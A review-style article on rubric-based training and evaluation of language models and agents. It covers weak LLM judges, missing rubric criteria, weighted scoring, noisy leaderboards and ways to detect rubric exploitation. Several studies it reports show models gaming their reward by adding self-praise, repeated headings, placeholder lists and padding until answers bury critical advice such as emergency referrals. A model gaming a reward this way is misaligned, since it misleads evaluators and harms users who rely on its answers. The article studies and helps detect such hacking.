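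*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found a larger gap with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, marked the same answers every 20 steps. On HealthBench-Hard, the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%, while the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the score Claude gave had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

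If the judge were lenient by a fixed amount, one curve would not rise while the other fell. Almost all its errors also gave too much credit. Late in the medical run, GPT-4o-mini credited about 40% of all criteria against Claude's judgement, while at the last checkpoint it refused credit that Claude would have given on at most 3.1%. By then, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. This study also comes from Scale AI and uses the same weak judge, so it provides little evidence of how other cheap judges would behave.

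In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would learn to exploit quirks they had added to a judge. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B with a judge that gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature: certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. They tried each quirk on two sets of questions, and the model learned to exploit it in six of the eight runs. With the bonus for self-praise, the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without any bonus raised it to 47.4.

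The timing varied from step 68 to step 478, and the model generally found a quirk sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers. The other two runs showed no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced the feature by chance and so had little opportunity to learn that it earned reward. A published rubric removes that obstacle. For example, the author of a skill can read in Pantheon AI's framework that a three-column reference table earns a bonus point.

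### What the rubric leaves out

A more accurate judge cannot fix a rubric that lacks the right criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the medical model they had trained with the stronger judge and from the untrained model. The three panel models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without seeing it.

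The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. These are the averages:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because rubrics mostly reward an answer for containing things. They had a model classify the 12,956 criteria for these questions. Criteria that ask for a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether the answer is correct, or that something is absent, carried 8.6%. Over training, the share of the first kind met by the model being trained rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its average answer grew from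 2,086 characters to 5,778.

A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer could be wrong, rambling or misleading. The pattern fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, but they did not train on a rubric with more penalties, so they have not shown that the missing penalties caused the pattern.

The rubric-free judges were not neutral either, because their instructions told them to rate conciseness and to put a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. The correctness scale also counted false claims, so an answer with more claims would tend to score lower even if the same share of them were false. This seems to be roughly what happened, since answers to the same question had more incorrect claims as they included more of what the rubric asked for, but the proportion of incorrect claims barely changed. Five false statements in a long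 answer are still worse for a patient than two in a short one, but the training seems to have made the model say more rather than made its individual claims less accurate.

The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench. Both sets of judges had a majority preference on 718 conversations. The judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of these, and the judges without it preferred the untrained model on 57%. The rubric-free judges' average overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which criteria about correctness and things to avoid carry 22.5% of the weight. That could explain why the rubric scores were less one-sided, but not why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because the model had trained on other rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw HealthBench's. The smaller drop in their ratings was probably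 due to HealthBench's questions.

A study that trained no model gives more direct evidence of missing criteria. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, had a model insert one clinically relevant error into each, and scored both versions against the benchmark's own rubric. The 13 types of error included wrong doses and treatments that are dangerous in pregnancy. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

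The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie between the two versions. On a scale where 1 means the rubric always scores the original higher and 0.5 means it does no better than chance, HealthBench scored 0.599. HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark built from clinicians' own conversations with AI, scored close to 0.5. It has about two criteria per question in the sample, compared with eleven for HealthBench.

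Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics missed most often, though the reviewers agreed that these errors mattered. A rubric catches a wrong dose only if its author included the correct one. Farrow and colleagues planted these errors, so their results don't show how often models make them. But a judge faces the same problem when a skill has one wrong command among otherwise good instructions.

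### How easy points pay for a missed decision

Weighted-sum scoring creates a further incentive even when the judge is accurate and the rubric contains the right criteria. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion i, and suppose all the weights are positive. Then

expected score = 100 × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

If training raises pᵢ by an amount d and leaves the other probabilities alone, the expected score rises by

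100 × wᵢd / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The other probabilities do not appear in this expression, so a reminder to drink water adds the same amount to the score whether or not the answer tells the patient to go to hospital. Suppose both criteria have the same weight. The model can easily learn to add the reminder to every answer, which might raise its probability from 0.2 to 1. Better medical reasoning might raise the probability of a correct referral from 0.4 to 0.5. The first change would add eight times as much to the expected score as the second.

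Now take ten criteria of equal weight for a question about a sick baby, and two answers, P and Q.

| Group of criteria | Number | Met by P | Met by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| How urgent the problem is and what to do | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Care at home | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Background information | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Q misses the critical criterion in the first group, which is telling the parent to take the baby to hospital tonight. Q loses one point for that and gains three elsewhere. If these were the model's two answers to a training question, their average score would be 7, so training would make answers like Q more likely and answers like P less likely.

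Giving the critical criterion more weight helps, but only to a point. Its weight would have to exceed the weights of all the other criteria combined to guarantee that other points could never make up for missing it. The rest of the rubric would then decide less than half the score, and a second critical criterion could not have the same guarantee. It also isn't always clear where the weights come from. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival medical benchmark, argues that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another.

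#### Coverage rose and appropriateness fell

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested the effect of this incentive by training Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical questions, with a weighted sum as the reward. The researchers repeated the run three times and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which concern whether the answer makes the right decision for this user and makes it clear.

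| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| Appropriateness | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| Average length in characters | 3,000 | 11,700 |

With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from about 62 to 29.5. The researchers also retrained the smaller model and checked it every 50 steps. Most of the decline came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8.

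In one HealthBench conversation, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation. The first requires an emergency referral that does not get lost in a long or unclear answer. The second requires the model either to find out what it needs to know to judge the urgency or to give advice for each likely situation.

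The model had trained on RubricHub's questions and rubrics rather than HealthBench's, so coverage was already a held-out measure. Someone who checked only coverage would have seen higher scores on new questions with new rubrics and concluded that the training worked. But appropriateness is also a rubric score, so the table compares one rubric with another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. On HealthBench's set of physician labels, its agreement with the physicians was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but it did noticeably worse on criteria about the complexity of an answer.

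The researchers attribute the decline in appropriateness to adding up points. To test this, they kept the criteria word for word and changed only how they were converted into a reward. When the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score from 1 to 10, appropriateness ended at 36.7 instead of 26.0. Grouping related criteria and requiring all the criteria in a group to be met worked nearly as well. The way criteria are combined therefore matters, but the gain of 10.7 points is less than two-fifths of the 28.1 the model had lost, so the rest of the decline must have other causes.

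Reweighting the criteria had no effect, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Appropriateness was 25.3 after the researchers tripled the weight of criteria they considered critical, removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, and penalized needless medical tests.

### Answer length and the choice of judge

The trained model wrote almost four times as much as the untrained one, which may explain its lower appropriateness score. The researchers halved the maximum length of an answer during training, which made the answers 42% shorter. Appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1. Shortening answers is therefore not always enough to restore appropriateness, but these answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's average. In another set of runs, the researchers penalized the model for moving away from its original behaviour. With the heaviest penalty, answers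 averaged 4,100 characters and appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4, so the model had learned little. Neither result shows how a model would do if it learned to satisfy the rubric while keeping its answers as short as the untrained model's.

Rubric scores do not always depend on length. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compared several training methods on HealthBench and found almost no correlation between an answer's length and its score (at most 0.08 in either direction), while Mahmoud and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51. These findings are compatible because Mahmoud and colleagues followed answers to the same question as they grew longer during training, while the other study compared answers to different questions. None of the methods in that study produced long answers, with averages between 1,157 and 1,700 characters.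 Some benchmarks, such as HealthBench Professional, now adjust scores for length anyway (*InclusionMed*, 2026). This discourages padding but would not catch a short answer that gets the decision wrong.

The choice of judge changed the size of the decline but not its direction. Three judges scored appropriateness in the *Scoring Higher* experiment:

| Judge | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |
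| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |

Scores from Doubao-lite, which is from the same model family as the training judge, showed the smallest loss and the largest rise in coverage. A developer who evaluates a system with a judge closely related to the one used in training may therefore miss most of the harm. The drop from 54.1 to 26.0 comes from a single judge, so it is not a general estimate of how much worse the answers were.

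The researchers also tried training the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, instead of training it directly on the rubric reward. Its appropriateness score rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's. The quality of the example answers may account for much of that gain, but the result is consistent with the SkillCoach experiment, in which a rubric also worked well as a filter on examples. Choosing the best of six gives a model far less chance to exploit a rubric's weaknesses than hundreds of steps of training on the score.

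### Where the answers did not get worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the training in science, general dialogue and writing. To compare fields, the researchers scored appropriateness on four general criteria: whether an answer dealt with the main request first, fit the user's situation, left out unhelpful or repeated material, and separated what is known from what is uncertain. The judge also compared up to 300 pairs of answers in each field without a rubric. The last two columns show how many times it preferred the untrained model's answer and the trained model's answer. In the remaining pairs, it found a tie or its preference depended on the order of the answers.

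| Field | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: untrained / trained | GPT-5.6-luna: untrained / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 136 / 71 | 229 / 16 |
| Science | −11.2 | 3 / 262 | 151 / 15 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 45 / 138 | 81 / 99 |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0 / 292 | 4 / 266 |

Every writing measure improved, including the score on a separate writing benchmark, which rose from 49.2 to 64.6. In dialogue, appropriateness fell somewhat, mostly because of repeated or unnecessary material, but both judges still preferred the trained model overall.

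Whether the science answers improved depends on what a reader wants. The trained model's answers covered more but were less focused, and the two judges disagreed almost completely about whether the added coverage was worth the loss of focus. Multiple-choice exams, which need no rubric or judge, don't settle the question. The trained model averaged 44.7% on 198 hard science questions, up from 41.1%, but its three runs ranged from 39.4% to 48.0%. On a medical exam, the medical model's score fell from 65.2% to 62.6%.

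The researchers could not explain why writing improved. The number of criteria does not explain it, because the writing and medical rubrics were about equally long. The decline in science may have been smaller than in medicine because many science criteria required an actual derivation, so the model could not satisfy them just by mentioning a term. A piece of writing seldom depends on one decision that makes everything else worthless if it is wrong, so its merits may add up roughly as a weighted sum assumes. If so, this kind of scoring is safer for a skill that covers writing in a company's style than for one that covers deploying software, where one wrong command can undo the value of all the other steps.

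## When a narrow lead decides the ranking

In those experiments, training moved some scores by tens of points. The leaders in a ranking of skills or agents are usually much closer together, often within a point or two. The strongest case for treating such margins as noise is that many top places are ties, so asking which leader is best is a mistake whether or not any of them has gamed the score.

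The best evidence for this comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems whose maintainers publish which problems each entry solved. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared adjacent entries in the top thirty. In all 29 pairs, chance could easily explain the difference. In the typical pair, the totals differed by one problem, but 61 problems were solved by only one of the two agents. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found the same among the leaders on two other agent benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified. All three benchmarks use tests, so lenient judges can't be the cause of these ties.

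### How to tell a lead from luck

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 84 tasks once. Both solve 35 of them and neither solves 33. A alone solves 9 and B alone solves 7, so A leads by 44 tasks to 42. Only the 16 tasks on which they differ tell us anything about which is better. If a is the number that only A solves, b the number that only B solves, and n the number of tasks, then

lead = 100 × (a − b) / n

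standard error = 100 × √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

The lead is 2.4 points and its standard error is 4.8, which is roughly how far the lead would move if the benchmark had used a different set of 84 tasks of the same kind. A 95% interval runs from about −7 to +12 points, so B could be clearly better. If two equally good agents disagreed on 16 tasks, they would split them at least as unevenly as 9 to 7 about 80% of the time. If the agents kept disagreeing at this rate, the benchmark would need about 1,300 tasks for a 2.4-point lead to be twice its standard error.

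This is a paired comparison, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for language models. As with skill lift, pairing removes the effect of happening to draw an unusually hard set of tasks. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error would be 7.7 points instead of 4.8. For the same reason, checking only whether two systems' error bars overlap is risky. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) notes that a paired test can reliably order systems even when their intervals overlap, and can fail to separate them even when the intervals don't.

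Failing to find a difference between two systems also doesn't show that they are equal. Dong and colleagues' test on SWE-bench Verified would usually detect a gap of about 6.3 points, while the largest gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.4. Some of those agents may really be two or three points better than others, which might matter to a company that runs an agent thousands of times a day, but the company can't identify them from the leaderboard.

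### Why the winner's score is probably too high

Picking the highest score adds a further error. Each system's score may be fair on its own, but the one that comes first is more likely than the rest to have been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from the study of auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the most. For N equally good systems with independent errors, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate as

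overestimate = σ × m

where σ is the standard error of each score and m is the expected largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. With a standard error of 3 points, the result depends on the number of systems as follows:

| Equally good systems | m | Expected overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 9 | 1.49 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 points |

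In a comparison of nine identical systems, we should expect the highest score to be about 4.5 points above the average by chance. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that this effect is largest when the systems are equally good and shrinks when one is better.

Real overestimates are often smaller than this, because agents that attempt the same tasks share much of their luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated these overestimates by drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the systems again on each sample. On SWE-bench Verified, the two joint leaders scored 79.2%, which they estimated was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. A rise that small is weak evidence of a better agent, although some of the seven may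 reflect real improvements, and the 0.9-point estimate is only for the current leaders.

Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest overestimate on a set of only 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues checked their method by ranking systems on half the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The leader's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. They calculate that halving the overestimate takes about four times as many tasks.

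The top-scoring skill can still be the right choice when its score is inflated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that someone who wants the best true outcome needs only to choose correctly, not to estimate the value of that choice accurately. If two skills cost the same and a user knows nothing else about them, the higher scorer is the better choice, though the user should expect it to perform less well than its score indicates.

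#### What this does to lift on single tasks

The same error affects anyone who uses measured lift to decide when an agent should load a skill. Zhang and Long reanalysed 8,769 public runs from SkillsBench in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026). SkillsBench typically has three attempts per task with the skill and three without. For each combination of agent and task, they held back one attempt of each kind and used the others to judge whether the skill helped. Where the skill had seemed to hurt, the average loss was 55.6 points in the attempts used for judging and 6.9 in those held back. Choosing whichever option had looked better did 1.65 points worse than always loading the skill.

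SkillsBench reported that skills made 13 tasks worse. Zhang and Long found no task with a statistically significant loss, while 30 of the 83 they could check had a significant gain. The average benefit of skills therefore looks real, but the list of harmed tasks is mostly unreliable. Some of the harm may still be real. They estimate that with three attempts per condition, the standard error of one task's lift is about 10 points, even after averaging over 18 combinations of model and harness, so a true loss of less than about 24 points would often go unnoticed.

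A tuning loop selects edits repeatedly, so it can keep harmful edits by luck as well as useless ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes an edit whose true harm equals the standard error of its measured effect. If both are 3 points, the loop accepts the edit about one time in six, and when it does, the edit appears to raise the score by about 1.6 points.

### Why one attempt is too few

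An agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested twelve configurations of model, harness and sampling temperature, running each on all 500 problems ten times. Across these identical repeats, a configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model pick its most likely next word every time, did not remove the variation.

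A small difference early in a run can determine whether an agent succeeds. In one example, an agent had to change a class in Django, a library for building websites. Its two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then, in one run, the agent searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many complete runs per agent it takes to detect an improvement four times out of five. With typical variation, a 1-point improvement needs 36 runs, a 2-point improvement needs 9, and a 10-point improvement may need only one. These figures cover luck between runs on the same 500 problems. They don't cover luck in which problems the benchmark contains, which repeats cannot reduce. For two agents that each make k attempts at n tasks,

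(standard error)² = (T + R/k) / n

where T is how much the true difference between the agents varies from task to task, and R is the variance that luck adds to a single pair of attempts. If luck between runs made up half the variance in the 84-task example, ten attempts per task would cut the standard error from 4.8 to 3.5 points. No number of attempts would take it below 3.4.

This is a problem for *SkillBuffBench*, which is designed to run each of four tasks three times in every condition. It could measure performance on those four tasks fairly well and still provide little evidence about performance on other tasks. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) is closer to the design that follows from the formula. It ran every test task five times per condition, for nearly 30,000 runs with skills, and compared conditions task by task.

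Most published skill scores rest on much less evidence. Of the skills for which NVIDIA has published results, 85% had one attempt per task and 15% had two, and NVIDIA gave no confidence intervals. These gaps matter little for its overall averages, which combine thousands of runs and show large lifts. But the average lifts for individual products ranged from about +2 to +46. A single attempt per task can't show whether a skill near the bottom of that range helps at all, or which of two skills a few points apart is better.

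One task can also account for a whole lead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one configuration beat another by 0.054, and a single task had contributed an advantage of 0.300. The scoring program reported three decimal places, although each configuration had been run only once.

### How narrow margins favour rubric-matching

Luck doesn't favour anyone in particular, but rubric-matching does. To see how the two combine, treat a skill's score as the sum of three parts:

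score = usefulness + rubric fit + noise

Rubric fit is how much a skill's score rises or falls because of how well it matches the criteria, apart from how useful it is. More tasks and attempts reduce the noise but not the effect of rubric fit, because the rubric stays the same.

Without noise, a skill worth 80 points with a fit bonus of 3 scores 83 and beats a skill worth 82 with no bonus. The same bonus would not be enough to beat a skill worth 90. Adjusting a few headings can therefore win a close race, but an author who is far behind can only catch up by making a better skill.

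The effect on a whole ranking depends on how much usefulness varies compared with fit. If U and F are their standard deviations and the two are independent, then

correlation between score and usefulness = U / √(U² + F²)

The table takes F as 2 points. The last two rows also assume normal distributions.

| | U = 10 points | U = 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and usefulness | 0.98 | 0.45 |
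| Chance that the higher scorer of two is more useful | 94% | 65% |
| Expected overestimate of the winner among nine | 0.6 points | 2.7 points |

The rubric is equally flawed in both columns, but it ranks skills almost perfectly when their quality varies widely and only modestly well when they are nearly equal.

This illustration uses invented numbers, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that usefulness and fit are independent. Authors who are careful about the criteria may also be careful about the substance. If usefulness and fit had a correlation of 0.5, the 0.45 in the last column would rise to 0.76. If authors instead gained fit at the expense of usefulness, with a correlation of −0.5, it would fall to zero, and the ranking would contain no information about usefulness.

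A fit bonus can exist without anyone gaming a score. Zhang and Long found three SkillsBench tasks in which passing the test depended on information that was in the skill but not in the task. One task asked for the distance from an earthquake to a plate boundary. Three ways of measuring identified the same earthquake, but the test accepted only the distance from one map projection, which the skill named. Leaving out the three tasks lowered the average lift from 17.6 to 15.3 points. Some of that 2.3-point difference may reflect real help, since the skills also contained general guidance, but it is about as large as many of the leads that decide rankings.

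Dong and colleagues report a real case closer to the model. Other researchers had written stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 17.7% of the typical agent's accepted fixes. The rejected share differed between agents by about 2 points, while neighbours in the ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. So some agents got more undeserved credit than others, and the difference could be larger than the typical lead.

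Correcting the scores reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied. But deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8, so the original order was already close to random. The correction had a greater effect on the ranking as a whole. Before it, the test could not separate 23 of the top thirty agents from the leader, and afterwards that group shrank to five.

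### Nine ways to set up Claude Code

Those examples use tests, whereas *Nine Claude Code frameworks, three tasks, three judges* (April 2026) shows what happens in a close contest scored by rubric. It compares plain Claude Code and eight add-ons for it, some of them collections of skills. Each setup used the same model to build a feature, fix a bug and reorganise some code in one company's software. Three judges from different companies then marked the code on a 20-item rubric, without knowing which setup had produced it.

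After 756 judgments, the 95% intervals of the top four setups overlapped on every task, and the author told readers to treat them as tied. The study also lists twelve flaws. Its author had built one of the nine setups, which came seventh or eighth, and chose the tasks, rubric and judges during the study rather than in advance. All the code was in one programming language. On a 200-point scale, individual judges' average scores were up to about 25 points above or below the panel's average.

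The most serious flaw for the ranking is that the intervals treat repeated judgments of the same code as independent. In *AI Coding Tool Benchmark* (Tran, 2026), a later version with 864 judgments, each setup received 18 judgments for bug fixing, but these came from only two attempts, which three judges each marked three times. Marking the same code again measures the judges' consistency rather than the setup's, so the true intervals are wider.

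The later version added one more round of judging for two of the tasks but no new code, and this swapped first and second place. The new leader scored 0.273 standard deviations to the runner-up's 0.270. Plain Claude Code came third, so the study offers no good evidence that any of the add-ons is better than none.

Tran writes that the top four's intervals overlap on every task, but on bug fixing the leader's interval (178.9 to 182.7) is entirely above plain Claude Code's (171.5 to 178.1). These intervals are too narrow, so the gap isn't convincing evidence that the leader is better at fixing bugs. The study also doesn't show that the four are equal. Tran estimates that on the two smaller tasks the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 to 20 points. On the reorganising task, the judges' rankings of the work had almost nothing in common.

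### The same runs with three judges

A change of judge can also reorder close competitors. Tessl's Simon Maple had six models attempt five tasks for each of eleven skills, and had three judges score the results with the same rubrics. These are the average scores with skills that Maple (2026), in *Your benchmarks are lying to you, and your judge is to blame!*, reports:

| Model | Claude Sonnet as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge |
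|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.5 | 89.2 | 96.5 |
| Composer | 90.5 | 88.0 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7 | 86.5 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.3 | 91.9 | 75.7 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 85.1 | 72.9 | 78.1 |

As judges, Sonnet gave scores 6.9 points higher on average than GPT-5.5. The gap varied between models, so the ranking depended on the judge. GPT-5.3 came third with Sonnet as judge and fifth with the other two, and one model's score on a single skill differed by 47 points depending on the judge. When the judges' scores are averaged, second, third and fourth place are only 0.3 points apart.

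Maple concludes that judges favour their own model family, though not uniformly. Some judges may well favour themselves, but the paper's results don't show a consistent preference for a family. Opus gave itself 4.6 points more than the other two judges gave it on average, but it was almost as generous to GPT-5.5, at 4.4 points above the other judges. GPT-5.5 gave itself 1.5 points less than the other judges did, but it marked the other five models an average of 6.8 points lower, so it was lenient with itself by its own standards. Sonnet, from the same family as Opus, was more generous to three of the GPT models than to Opus.

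Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, compares a GPT-4o-mini judge with human experts on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' runs that the experts labelled as successes or failures. The experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, with 33.9% to GPT-4o's 32.8%, but the judge's labels put GPT-4o first. The judge overstated success rates by 7.9 points overall, and because the leaders were only about one point apart, overstating GPT-4o's rate slightly more than Claude's was enough to change the winner.

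### Which leads hold up

Defenders of rankings reply that this problem affects small gaps but not large ones, and the evidence mostly supports them. The SWE-bench comparison by Liu and colleagues also covered a larger set of 2,294 problems, on which entries scored from 0.2% to 52.6%. On that set, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed by more than chance would explain. *SimuVerity* (2026), a benchmark for building engineering models, ran six agent systems three times on each of 101 tasks and could sort them into four groups. *DataTrace* (2026) reports a clear best and worst among seven models, with overlaps in the middle, and describes its results as capability "bands".

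Large differences also hold up better than small ones when the judge changes. GPT-5-Codex came last with all three of Maple's judges. Opus 4.7 came first with all three, but its lead was only 0.8 points with GPT-5.5 as judge. The judges also scored the same runs, so their agreement can't show whether Opus would win again if the runs were repeated. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) had three judges review the text of 145 skills for NVIDIA. The strictest and most lenient judges were about 1.5 points apart on a ten-point scale, but the judges put the skills in largely the same order.

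Maple adds that judges agree when a criterion has a checkable yes-or-no answer, such as whether the agent deleted a file. Scores on skills that call for a judgement of quality could move by 25 points. This is one company's experience with its own benchmark, but the explanation is plausible, since a yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for strict and lenient judges to differ. Such agreement makes a score more repeatable, but the criterion may still be a poor one, because three judges can correctly agree that an agent did something that wasn't useful.

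For the same reason, a large lead is unlikely to be noise but may still come from matching the rubric. In Tessl's study, skills raised Opus 4.8's instruction-following score by 28 points, which is far too much to be luck, but the criteria came from the skills themselves. Wide gaps were trustworthy in the model above because fit was assumed to vary by only 2 points. If authors can gain 20 points by matching the rubric, a 15-point lead may be weak evidence of usefulness, however many times someone repeats the test.

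A tie can also mislead, by hiding a difference between models when the score leaves out something users value. Dong and colleagues ran four models on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity, such as running time, but report only a pass or a fail. Three of the models tied on passes. All their runs passed a task about speeding up a financial calculation, but Claude Opus 5's typical solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting point, while the other two models' solutions were 1.3 times as fast. Tied models can also differ in cost. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30% on a benchmark of scientific data analysis, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much to run.

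## How to detect that a system has been optimised for the rubric

A higher score can come from better work, luck or rubric-matching. Repeated runs can rule out luck, but distinguishing better work from rubric-matching requires a second measurement, such as another judge's marks, the score of a deliberately altered answer, or results on criteria and tasks not used in the optimisation. Researchers developed several of these methods for models in training, and some are easier to apply to skills than others.

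### Checking new credits with a stronger panel

When a system starts to meet more criteria, some of the new credit is real and some is judge error. Mahmoud and colleagues measure the error with an exploitation rate, which they calculated every 25 training steps on 300 test questions in each field:

1. The model answers the questions, and the training judge marks the answers against their rubrics.
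2. The researchers pick out the criteria that the judge credits now but did not credit at the previous check.
3. Three stronger models mark the same answers against the same rubrics.
4. A new credit counts as wrong only if all three reject it.

Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i. Let cᵢ be 1 if the judge has newly credited it and 0 if not, and let rᵢ be 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 if not. Then

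exploitation rate = 100 × (w₁c₁r₁ + w₂c₂r₂ + … + wₙcₙrₙ) / (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 10, 6 and 4. All three panel members reject the first, two reject the second and none rejects the third. The rate is 10/20, or 50%, because only the first is rejected unanimously. If a majority were enough to reject a credit, the rate would be 16/20, or 80%.

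With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on models two and four times as large. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

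The trend in the share of newly met criteria that were wrongly credited is better evidence of exploitation than its level. A criterion that has just changed from unmet to met is often a borderline case where judges disagree, so an imperfect judge might produce a steady rate of roughly 15% to 21% without any exploitation. A rising rate could also mean that real improvements had become rarer while the number of wrongly credited criteria stayed the same. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because that number grew too.

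Mahmoud and colleagues call the rate a lower bound on the true error, since a credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it. That holds only if the panel rarely rejects something an expert would accept. The panel's unanimous verdicts agreed with the experts' labels about as well as its individual members did, at roughly 80 out of 100, which is too low to assume such rejections are rare. The panel also uses the same rubric as the training judge, so the rate can't show whether the rubric is missing a criterion.

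Yang and colleagues used a simpler version, with one stronger judge and no restriction to new credits. In their medical run, the gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 points. They draw conclusions only from this widening, not from the gap's size. Because the stronger judge's errors could change as the answers change, they also examined the answers.

Someone tuning a skill could do the same after each edit. They would need a second opinion only on the criteria that changed from unmet to met, which would limit the extra grading.

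### Comparing a model's answers with and without the rubric

Running three leading models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It relies on models scoring far better on a rubric when their instructions include it. If training is working, the answers a model gives without the rubric should become more like those it gives with the rubric.

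A language model assigns a probability to each token it could write next. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and dividing by the number of tokens makes long and short answers comparable. The researchers had the model write ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its instructions. They then calculated how probable the same model found each answer with the rubric and without it:

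gap = average log-probability given the question alone − average log-probability given the question and rubric

The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the two kinds of answer converge. A gap of −0.3 means removing the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less probable, compared with about 10% for a gap of −0.1.

In each of the four training runs, the self-internalization gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap was also a usable signal for when to stop training, because it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run. The training score from the weak judge couldn't be used this way, because it was highest at or near the end of training, after the panel's score had already peaked.

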